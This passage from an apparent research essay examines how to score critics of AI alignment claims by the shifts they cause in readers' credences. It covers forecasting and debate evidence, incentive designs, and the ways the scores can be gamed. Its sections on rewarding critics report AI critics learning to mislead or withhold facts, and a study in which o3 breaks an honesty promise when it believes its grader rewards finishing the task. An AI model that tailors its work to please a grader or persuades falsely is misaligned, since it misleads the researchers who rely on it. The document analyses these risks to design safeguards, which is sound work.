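Combining judges' answers helped more than having the judges talk. Majority votes of human judges were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and the accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when the panel had to reach a consensus. A judge who was outnumbered but right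 gave in more often than one who was outnumbered but wrong (26% against 18% in panels of three). Panels of different models showed the reverse. Organisers who use a panel to supply a proxy outcome should therefore collect members' credences privately and average them, rather than ask the panel to agree on a number.

Readers also respond differently to a critic as they get to know it. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but that lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question, mostly because of questions where Claude defended the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

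A laboratory should welcome this kind of learning, but it complicates the scores. Readers of a critic's tenth critique remember the first nine, so the shift it produces partly measures the critic's reputation. If two critics always appear in the same order, the organisers can't tell whether a smaller shift for the second is due to a weaker argument or to readers having become more suspicious.

### Experts and slow questions

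There is much less evidence from real experts. After four months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants still disagreed enough about AI risk to justify the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks in that project, median credences in a catastrophe by 2100 moved only slightly, from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The worried group's odds fell from about 333 times the sceptics' odds to about 208 times, which closed roughly 8% of the distance between the two groups on the log-odds scale.

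We will learn little from the outcome about who moved in the right direction. If no catastrophe happens, the log gain is +0.065 for the worried group's shift and −0.0002 for the sceptics'. These numbers are tiny given that 22 people each spent at least 25 hours, and we would have to wait until 2100 to get them.

The tournament's shorter questions are more useful. On the following AI questions, both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened.

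| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the experts' rationales had persuaded a typical superforecaster to adopt the experts' figures, the average log gain over the four questions would have been +1.04, more than the probe critic can earn from a failed test. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so they count for much less than four independent successes. Adopting the experts' figures on climate technology would have made superforecasters less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram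 in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 0.01 million tonnes a year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 and experts 0.60.

On the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. A critic who answered every ambitious claim with "things will go on as before" might therefore have earned a good score without understanding any of the subjects. Organisers should score such a stock critique alongside the real ones. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging several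 readers' credences is likely to improve accuracy more than finding the ideal type of reader.

Scientists who have tested a dispute together describe changes in their views that a single credence can't capture. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects in which opponents had jointly designed a study. Few had given up their original theory. More often, they had learned under which conditions each side's prediction held. One found that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the contradiction. Another said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

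In the probe dispute, someone might come to think that the probe will work on plain false answers but not on misleading true ones. Their credence in the broad claim could stay at 0.70 even though their view had changed a great deal. This is another reason to ask several narrow questions.

These accounts come from memory, and only from people whose projects were published or close to it, so they leave out failed collaborations. One scholar thought both sides had shifted and added, "We should have measured this (but didn't)". Another, whose model the data had supported, said that the other team probably had to change its view but was slow to do so.

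The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a panel that asks AI experts for forecasts repeatedly, so it could supply credences from before and after an influential critique. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to one of the panel's early results. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of that scenario. But a panellist could answer 23% while being certain that the colleagues who said so would be wrong. After readers objected, the institute restored the original wording. Their criticism improved the report without changing anyone's forecast, so a score based on shifts would have given them no credit.

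### From minutes to years

There is decent evidence that, on short factual questions, true arguments move people more than false ones and a reply from the other side helps people keep correct beliefs. Either result could be weaker in long research disputes, which differ from those questions in several ways.

| | Short-question experiments | A dispute about an alignment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Usually known before the argument starts | Unknown, perhaps for years |
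| Reader | Usually a paid non-expert | A researcher, often with a stake in the answer |
| Side the critic takes | Assigned, and wrong about half the time | Chosen by the critic |
| Last credence | Minutes after the argument | Weeks or months later |

The most serious difference is probably that the answer isn't known yet. Michael and colleagues' debaters could quote passages from the story, marked as genuine, and an honest debater could usually find one that supported the correct answer. When the decisive test hasn't been run, the critic who is right may have no better evidence than the critic who is wrong, and the advantage of true arguments could shrink or disappear.

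Expertise could make researchers more or less likely than quiz takers to shift toward the truth. A researcher can check a claim about training data that a quiz taker would have to judge by how plausible it sounds. But unlike quiz takers, researchers have careers and reputations tied to particular answers, and the scholars in adversarial collaborations mostly kept their theories.

How often real critics are right is also unknown. The experiments set that share at about half, which was barely enough, or not enough, for a single persuasive voice to improve people's beliefs. Critics of alignment research choose their own targets and mostly believe what they write, so they may be right much more than half the time. But they may be right less than half the time if they are drawn to unpopular claims rather than false ones.

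A study of moderate size could test whether true arguments keep their advantage when readers are experts and nobody yet knows the answer. In each of several dozen experiments like METR's trial of AI programming tools, researchers would give a critique to some forecasters, chosen at random. The study would not show whether the advantage lasts through a dispute of five or ten years, in which readers encounter hundreds of other arguments and the claim itself may change.

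## What happens when people or AI systems are rewarded by the score

When a laboratory pays critics by their gains, or trains an AI critic on those gains, it encourages critics to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. How much harm this does depends on exactly what the laboratory rewards.

### Paying experts to explain themselves

*Tell Me Why*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, proposes the closest existing design to paying critics by the gain. A principal who wants an accurate probability pays both the experts, who have private information, and a supervisor, who reads what the experts submit.

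1. An expert arrives, sees all the earlier reports and the supervisor's credence after each one, and forms a belief.
2. The expert reports a probability and can also write a rationale, which takes effort.
3. The supervisor reads the report and states a new credence.
4. The next expert arrives, and so on until the process ends.
5. When the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor and the experts.

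Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The payments are

expert: *a* × (ln *p* after the report − ln *p* before it)

supervisor, for each report: ln *p* after the report − ln *p* at the start.

The principal chooses the scale *a*. Suppose the supervisor of the probe question starts with a credence of 0.70 that the probe will work. A critic lowers it to 0.45, the developers' reply raises it to 0.55, and the probe fails. With *a* = 1, the critic earns 0.606 and the developers lose 0.201. The supervisor earns 0.606 for the credence of 0.45 and 0.405 for the credence of 0.55.

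These payments alone give experts no reason to explain their reports. The supervisor has no private information, and each expert has already taken the earlier reports into account. The supervisor therefore does best to copy the latest expert's number, whether that expert wrote only "0.45" or added two pages of explanation.

The missing explanations hurt later experts, who can't tell from the numbers alone whether two critics are relying on the same evidence. Suppose each critic has evidence that would, by itself, take a reader's credence from 0.70 to 0.45. If the evidence is independent, the reader should end at about 0.22. If both critics are relying on the same experiment, the reader should end at 0.45.

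The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring, and paying nothing for, any number given without a rationale. Experts who explain their numbers can expect a profit if *a* is large enough. If a critique takes $200 worth of the critic's time and has an expected log gain of 0.135, *a* must be about $1,500 for the expected payment to cover that time. The critic then receives about $910 if the probe fails and owes about $660 if it passes. If the laboratory waived the debt, the critic would do best by pushing the reader's credence all the way to 0, because being wrong would lose the critic no money.

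Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with this commitment, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and for experts to explain themselves. The result is weaker for the rationales than for the probabilities, because an expert earns the same for any rationale that supports the same probability. For example, a critic who distrusts the probe because of office gossip could cite the training template instead. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts partly for the supervisor's later accuracy, since a false rationale makes it harder for later experts to tell which evidence is new. They leave experiments to future work.

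The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior, updates by Bayes' rule and expects everyone else to be honest, and that the evidence follows a normal distribution with a known amount of overlap. In this model, a rationale is a list of the pieces of evidence behind a belief, so it can't be badly written or misleadingly vivid. The supervisor always ends at the expert's number, whereas a real reader may stop at 0.65 or overshoot to 0.30.

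Even with real readers, the reward gives critics a reason to use rhetoric to bring readers to the critic's own credence, but no further. A critic whose credence is 0.45 gets the best expected score if the reader also ends at 0.45. Under the Brier rule, pushing the reader on to 0.30 lowers the critic's expected gain from 0.0625 to 0.04. Adopting the critic's credence is good for readers if it is better than theirs, but the reward doesn't protect them from a critic who is sincerely and confidently wrong.

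The proof gives even less assurance when the critics are AI systems. It establishes an equilibrium in which no critic gains by deviating alone, but ten AI critics may be copies of one model with the same blind spots, and the proof doesn't rule out copies deviating together.

### Paying for movement alone

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training a system to change a person's belief as much as it can, with no outcome to check the result against. One model, the market maker, predicts what the person will eventually think about a question. Another, the trader, writes an argument meant to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader. If no further argument can shift the prediction, it should match what the person would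 believe after hearing every argument.

The trader's reward would be a bad one for a critic because it counts movement in either direction. A trader that takes a reader from 0.70 to 0.45, back to 0.70 and down to 0.45 again has produced 75 points of movement, while a single fall produces 25. If the probe fails, the log gain is +0.606 in both cases. Hubinger knew of a related problem with an older proposal by Katja Grace, which was to pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Christiano objected that the liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger's answer is to require a myopic trader, one that optimizes only its effect at the current step.

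A myopic trader may still make false arguments. Commenters pointed out that a person can stop changing their mind without having reached the right answer, and that the trader will look for the most persuasive arguments rather than the most relevant ones. Hubinger accepted that false arguments might convince people more than true ones. He hoped that later traders could question a saved copy of an earlier one, expose its lies and earn a reward for the resulting change in the person's beliefs.

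Fake evidence can also move credences. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* recounts how a little-known firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Shares in Stabenow's re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 before finishing the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted attention and perhaps a trading profit, though a statement on the firm's behalf denied any plan to move the market. Anyone who sold shares before the poll and bought them back at the low made money without waiting for the election.

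Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simple version of market making in which the same language model played both trader and market maker. They instructed the trader to shift the market maker's prediction as far as possible, over at most ten predictions. Compared with the model's own first answer, average accuracy on five sets of questions rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models, while the change for GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Some of the improvement may have come simply from the model thinking again. The researchers did not test deceptive traders, the most important case, and instead assumed that traders argued in good faith.

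### Readers who misreport

A reader who wants to help a critic can overstate their first credence. If the reader believes 0.70 but reports 0.85, then falls to 0.45, the critic's Brier gain from a failed probe rises from 0.29 to 0.52. The remedy is to reward the reader for the accuracy of the first credence at the same rate as the critic's gain, so that the reader loses as much as the critic gains from the exaggeration.

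This costs the laboratory a second set of payments, and it fails if the reader values the critic's good opinion more than the money. The organisers can instead take the starting credence from comparable readers who don't know the critic, but they then have to recruit more readers.

Readers may also understate how much their credence changed. Someone who told colleagues 0.70 last month and now believes 0.45 might report 0.60, because a large change looks like an admission of error. Given the reader's actual belief, this worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0225, which they may accept to look consistent. It also reduces the critic's expected gain from 0.0625 to 0.04.

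Criticising readers for small shifts could make matters worse, since the safest response would be not to shift at all. Small, steady shifts can also be honest. If a successful replication would probably have appeared by now, a reader should become a little more doubtful each week that none does. Keeping individual credences private removes most of the pressure to look consistent, but then nobody outside the organising team can check the records, and good readers can't build a public reputation.

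### Critics who choose their battles

A critic can raise an average score by avoiding hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves this for forecasters. Someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 will, on average, increase it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Scoring total gains instead of averages removes this reason to avoid hard questions, but critics can still raise their scores by choosing readers whose credences are far from the right one. If the right credence is 0.45, moving a reader there from 0.95 has an expected Brier gain of 0.25, four times the gain from moving a reader who starts at 0.70.

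The organisers could assign claims and readers at random. But knowing which claims to attack is a large part of a critic's skill, and random assignment would have specialists criticising work they don't understand. A reasonable compromise is to let critics choose some of their targets, assign the rest, and publish a separate score for each set.

Critics can also hold back facts that weaken their case. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), an event starts with a 10% chance. A striking fact raises the chance to 40%, and a further fact lowers it to 20%. A critic who knows both facts could reveal only the first.

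| The critic reveals | Reader's credence | Log gain the reader expects | Average log gain after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the striking fact | 0.40 | +0.311 | −0.047 |
| Both facts | 0.20 | +0.044 | +0.044 |

Hiding the second fact earns seven times as much as disclosing it if payment depends on the reader's immediate impression, but loses money on average if payment depends on the outcome. Waiting for the outcome therefore solves the problem, but it delays payment.

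Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own remedy doesn't need an outcome. Further copies of the AI system can add information, and the evaluator values each contribution at the end, in light of everything the copies have said. A copy that supplied the second fact would earn a reward for correcting the first. They also show that this fails when a false rebuttal takes little effort to make and a lot to answer, because a critic with a sound point will then keep quiet. A developer can write "our training lies were varied enough" in a minute, while proving otherwise may take a month of experiments. The laboratory would have to pay for those experiments separately.

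Prizes for the highest-ranked critics give them another reason to stay silent, because a critic's good points help rivals. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realising that sharing didn't benefit them. Ranking also rewards exaggeration. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 other players, a perfect forecaster raised their chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3% by distorting two forecasts. Paying for total gain instead of rank reduces both problems. Paying a whole group for its joint score also encourages sharing, although lazy members then get paid for other people's work.

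In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose paying traders for evidence as well as beliefs. If no outside event can settle the question, the market draws its answer at random, giving better odds to answers with more evidence behind them. They prove that a trader can gain only a small amount by withholding evidence. The weakness is that traders help produce the answer that determines their payment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) analyses this problem and tries to separate a submission's useful influence from its influence on the submitter's evaluation. For critiques, the simplest way to separate the two is to have an adjudicator who hasn't read them decide the answer.

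Critics who want their money soon will attack claims that could fail soon. Forecasters have the same incentive. One forecaster noted that a "yes" on a question about a US antitrust lawsuit would bring many points, while a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". The laboratory can counter this by holding back all payments until every claim in a batch has reached its deadline, but critics then wait years for money they have already earned, and those who can't afford to wait will do other work.

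### Training an AI critic on the gain

This delay is a bigger problem for an AI developer. Training by reward requires very many graded attempts, and the gain from a critique of an alignment claim may not be known for years. The developer will therefore train on questions with known answers or on a prediction of the gain.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write paragraphs on the subjects of trivia questions with known answers. A reader forecast the answer from each paragraph, and the model's reward was the log of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The reader's score before reading the paragraph is fixed for any one question, so this reward favours the same paragraphs as a reward for the gain in the reader's score would.

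Human readers were too slow to use during training, so Band and colleagues trained a model to imitate a reader's forecasts. They also penalised the writer for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, to stop it from exploiting the imitation's mistakes. When they later tested the writer with real people, the readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better than with a model trained only to be correct, and their accuracy was about the same. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions.

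This is encouraging evidence that rewarding a writer for readers' accuracy can work. But no writer had to talk an expert out of a mistaken belief, the readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew, and the paragraphs often included phrases such as "75% confidence", which a reader could copy.

Later projects use similar rewards. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model explains which of two images people prefer, and part of its reward depends on how far a second model's probability for the correct image rises above 0.5 after reading the explanation. This part of the reward is the same whether the second model ends at 0.05 or 0.50, so badly misleading explanations get no extra penalty. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains a model to write arguments for and against a claim and rewards arguments that lead to the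 correct verdict. Both methods require the answer in advance, so they can't be used for the open disputes where a laboratory most wants help.

For those disputes, it would be a serious mistake for a developer to predict the gain from the readers' own later credences. The expected Brier gain calculated that way is always the square of the shift, so the critic would learn to move readers as far as possible. If readers started at 0.70, the critic would earn the largest reward by convincing them that the probe is certain to fail. The critic would then be equivalent to Hubinger's trader, except that the developer would deploy it instead of discarding it.

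An independent forecaster's credence is a better proxy. If the forecaster says 0.30, the critic gets the highest reward when readers also end at 0.30. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes AI forecasters that could supply these credences and are trained with a log score on each forecast as a question develops. But the critic then learns to move readers to the forecaster's credence, even when it is mistaken, and gets a penalty for pointing out something the forecaster missed.

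Another option is to grade the critic's work instead of its effect. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes this approach with forecasting agents, using a rubric that scores each stage of their searching and reasoning and applies a fixed penalty for a fabricated fact or a leaked outcome. A similar rubric for critiques could give rewards within minutes, but only for the qualities its writers thought to include.

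All these substitutes give the critic a grader to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training makes models more responsive to what their grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

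| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues explain that developers may find this hard to train away because a model that correctly guesses the grader's wishes behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, and so gets the same reward. An AI critic of this kind could write excellent critiques where its grader can recognise a mistake, but write whatever looks good on claims that nobody can check.

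Developers could run the same test on a critic. One copy would learn that its grader prefers alarming critiques, and another that its grader prefers measured ones. A large difference between their critiques would be a warning that the critic tailors its work to the grader. Developers should also keep some human readers and resolved claims out of training for a final check. Resolved claims are scarce, so holding some back leaves fewer for training, and the check becomes less informative each time developers revise the critic in response to the results.

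### Experts who stop updating

Persuasive AI critics could also change how experts respond to arguments in general. Suppose an expert finds 80% of the arguments they hear for true claims convincing, and 20% of the arguments for false claims. A convincing argument then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which raises the expert's credence from 0.50 to 0.80. If an AI system can write convincing arguments 95% of the time for either side, finding one convincing is no evidence, and the expert should stay at 0.50.

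Some people worry that experts would then rarely change their minds, just as sensible laypeople rarely do when someone out-argues them on an unfamiliar subject. Much scientific progress depends on experts taking strange new ideas seriously. If they stopped, the gains of all critics, including honest human ones, would shrink towards zero. Hiding authors' names, which helps organisers grade arguments fairly, would make this worse, because readers couldn't tell which texts to be suspicious of.

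An AI system's persuasiveness and knowledge don't have to improve together. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude was more persuasive than humans both when it was right and when it was wrong. It could turn out that any AI system persuasive enough to cause this problem also knows more than any human expert, and that the problem therefore never matters. But people also have to decide whether to trust an AI system, and its superior knowledge doesn't help them if they can't tell whether it is being honest.

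The reply is stronger in fields where people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Few alignment claims can be checked in a similar way.

Publishing critics' gains could help experts decide which critics to be open-minded toward, by showing which ones move readers mainly when the critics are right. But a good record on resolved claims is weaker evidence of a critic's reliability on claims nobody can check, especially if the critic is an AI that may have learned to tell the two kinds of claims apart. Even with a trusted critic, readers should give more weight to evidence they can verify than to how convinced they feel.

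## Checking quick ratings of critiques against slow results

Once a laboratory has resolved a hundred or so claims, it can pool them to test whether experts' quick ratings of critiques predict the critiques' gains, though it will still know little about most individual critics. An expert can rate a critique in minutes, but measuring its gain may take years. If ratings predict gains, the laboratory can act on ratings while similar claims are still open.

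### What the quick measures record

Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including the centrality of the point it attacks, the strength of the attack, the correctness of its statements and its clarity (how well a careful reader can determine its meaning).

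Under the rubric, strength multiplied by centrality is the proportion by which the critique should reduce the credence of someone who had found the position compelling. If the position is the bare claim that the probe will pass, a critique that justifies a fall from 0.70 to 0.45 has a product of 0.25/0.70, or 0.36. If the position is the team's argument, the product is the share of the argument's effect that the critique removes. The reader in the example would give the probe a 0.40 chance of passing if the argument were unsound, so the argument adds 0.30. The critique removes 0.25 of that, which gives a product of 0.83. Organisers have to tell raters whether the position is the claim or the argument.

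The rubric excludes some of what makes a critique persuasive. Appeals to authority and confident wording add nothing to a critique's strength. A critique with one sound refutation among nine bad arguments keeps its full strength and loses points only for correctness. Rhetoric can still sway raters, but they have instructions to ignore it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports ratings of research proposals rather than critiques. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one, and an AI model does well by choosing the same one.

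DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, uses the opinion changes in deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four US polls and had people discuss them with one of six AI models. The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. A laboratory could copy this by having a few researchers spend two days on a dispute, with briefings from both sides, and comparing their average shift in credence with that of people who read only the critique.

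Similar average shifts can hide differences between individuals. Opinions spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. Participants' ratings of the models were also a poor guide to the models' influence. They rated DeepSeek's model well and GPT-5 much lower, yet the two had about the same effect on their views. Readers' ratings of how compelling a critique was may likewise be a poor guide to how it changed their credences.

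### What discussion did to the ratings

Cooper and colleagues tested their ratings on 52 critiques. Four raters independently rated all of them, and two more rated some. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences on each scale, where 0 means identical. The raters' initial ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the final group average, and their final ratings were between 0.058 and 0.069 from it.

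That convergence could have happened just because the most persuasive rater won everyone over, so it doesn't show that the ratings improved. Better evidence comes from Emery Cooper, the main rater, who rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings without seeing other people's. Her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so much of her movement came from checking her own work. She could also see ratings by AI models, but thought they helped little. This evidence isn't conclusive, because her ratings count towards the average and she may have persuaded the others. Encouragingly, the raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

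TASTE has a stronger safeguard against mutual persuasion. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss it and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
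|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement after discussion was no better than guessing. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and the difference between 59% and 68% is about one standard error, so discussion may not have helped the confident researchers either. Estimated agreement is higher in the final benchmark, at 77%, because Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

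The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 21% came from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment will settle. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Organisers could turn these into questions and record researchers' credences on them.

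### AI raters

If an AI model could rate critiques as well as experts do, a laboratory could have ratings within minutes. The research group Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect rater would probably score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of decision theory and a test of whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The best LMCA score was also well below its ceiling.

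Models do much worse on TASTE. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time in August, and the other models scored close to chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reported a November rerun in which two other new models scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models means little. Models are known to pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, which the researchers were told not to focus on.

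A model can disagree with experts because its judgement is worse than theirs or because it is better. Its agreement score falls in both cases, so a low score does not show that AI models have poor research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by experimental results instead. An AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The model was scored by how much computing it needed to match a human expert's score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals on paper, and the models were different too.

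LMCA, TASTE and DeliberationBench are all limited because they measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. People may agree after a discussion because one of them found a mistake or because one of them argues well. Even people who never meet can share an error, as many complexity theorists did in trusting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026. Careful agreement may be the best standard available for a question in ethics, but when an experiment will settle a claim, researchers can use the result to check whether the people who agreed were right.

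### A validation study

The study would rate critiques now and compare the ratings with gains later:

1. Choose the claims. The organisers write questions about 120 claims that experiments should settle within 18 months, and obtain one critique of each. They add a narrower question about the step that the critique attacks.
2. Rate the critiques. Three raters apply the LMCA rubric alone, then discuss their ratings and revise them. The organisers keep both versions, and also collect ratings from an AI model.
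3. Record the shifts. Ten researchers who aren't raters read each critique and give credences before and after. Another ten read reworded known points, for comparison.
4. Seal the records. The organisers fix the ratings, the credences and the planned analysis before any result arrives.
5. Compare. Once the questions resolve, the organisers calculate the gains and test what predicted them.

The ratings would take about 140 hours at 15 minutes each, with discussions as long as LMCA's, while the readers would need about 400 hours at 10 minutes per text. If the ratings prove reliable, they will save readers' time as well as years of waiting.

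The study needs many claims more than many critiques of each. Critiques of the same claim share one result, so the gain ranks them only by how they shifted readers' credences. If readers start at 0.70 and the probe fails, a critique that takes them to 0.30 has a larger gain than one that takes them to 0.45, even if the first relied on a bad argument. Only a comparison across claims can show whether ratings add anything.

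The simplest comparison assumes that the laboratory had time to act on only half of the critiques. The organisers add up the gains of the 60 critiques with the highest ratings, then the gains of the 60 with the largest shifts. If the first total is clearly higher, ratings were the better guide.

This comparison favours shift size, though, because shift size is part of the gain. When a critique lowers a reader's credence by *d*, and the midpoint between the old and new credences is *m*, the Brier gain is

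2*d*(*m* − *y*),

where *y* is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The shift determines how much is at stake, and the outcome determines whether the critic gains or loses.

To correct for this, the organisers can divide the total gain of a group of critiques by the sum of their squared shifts. The ratio is about +1 if the readers' later credences were right on average, about −1 if their original credences were right, and about 0 if the truth lay halfway between. They calculate it separately for critiques rated above and below average.

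| Ratio, high ratings | Ratio, low ratings | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Ratings show which shifts to trust, so the laboratory can use them while claims are open. |
| +1 | +1 | Readers already give weak critiques the right weight, so the shift is enough. |
| −1 | −1 | Readers should have ignored both groups, and neither measure is a safe guide. |
| −1 | +1 | Raters prefer misleading critiques, or critiques that expose bad arguments for true claims. |

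Real results will be less tidy. If every critique moves readers' credence from 0.70 to 0.45, distinguishing a ratio of +1 from −1 with 80% power takes about 115 claims, before allowing for the comparison group. Distinguishing +1 from 0 takes about 500. A study of 120 claims could therefore detect a large difference between good and bad ratings but would probably miss a modest one.

The narrower questions help explain the last row of the table. Suppose raters give a high score to the critique that all the training lies came from one role-play template. The probe then passes the main test but fails when the honest and lying prompts have the same form. The critique deserved its high rating, even though its gain on the main claim was negative. If ratings predict gains on the narrow questions but not on the main claims, the laboratory should keep its raters and warn readers that a claim can be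 true even when an argument for it has been refuted.

Keeping the ratings from before and after discussion lets the laboratory test whether discussion helps. If the revised ratings agree better with one another but predict gains no better, discussion has not made the raters more accurate, and the laboratory can skip the meetings. If the AI model's ratings disagree with the human ratings but predict gains better, benchmarks like LMCA and TASTE are underestimating that model.

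### Starting with old claims

Organisers could try the procedure on claims that already have answers. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, 17 had weakened less than that, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Raters could score critiques of the original papers, and organisers could compare the ratings with these results.

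Such a rehearsal would help find unclear instructions but would be a poor way to validate ratings. Nobody recorded readers' credences at the time, so their gains can't be calculated. Many raters will also know that newer models have stopped inventing citations. Most of the findings faded because models changed, which doesn't mean the original experiments were wrong. The stock critique "newer models won't do this" would have looked at least partly right about 39 of the 50 findings, while a critique that found a real error in an experiment might have looked wrong.

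Even a successful study of new claims would cover only those that resolve within 18 months, but the laboratory most needs ratings for claims that take much longer. The organisers can check whether ratings become less reliable for slower claims by comparing claims that resolved in the first six months with those that took a year or more. If ratings predict gains well in the first group but badly in the second, the laboratory shouldn't rely on them for disputes that may last a decade. If they predict gains equally well in both, using them for even slower claims is more reasonable, though still risky for claims that no experiment can settle.
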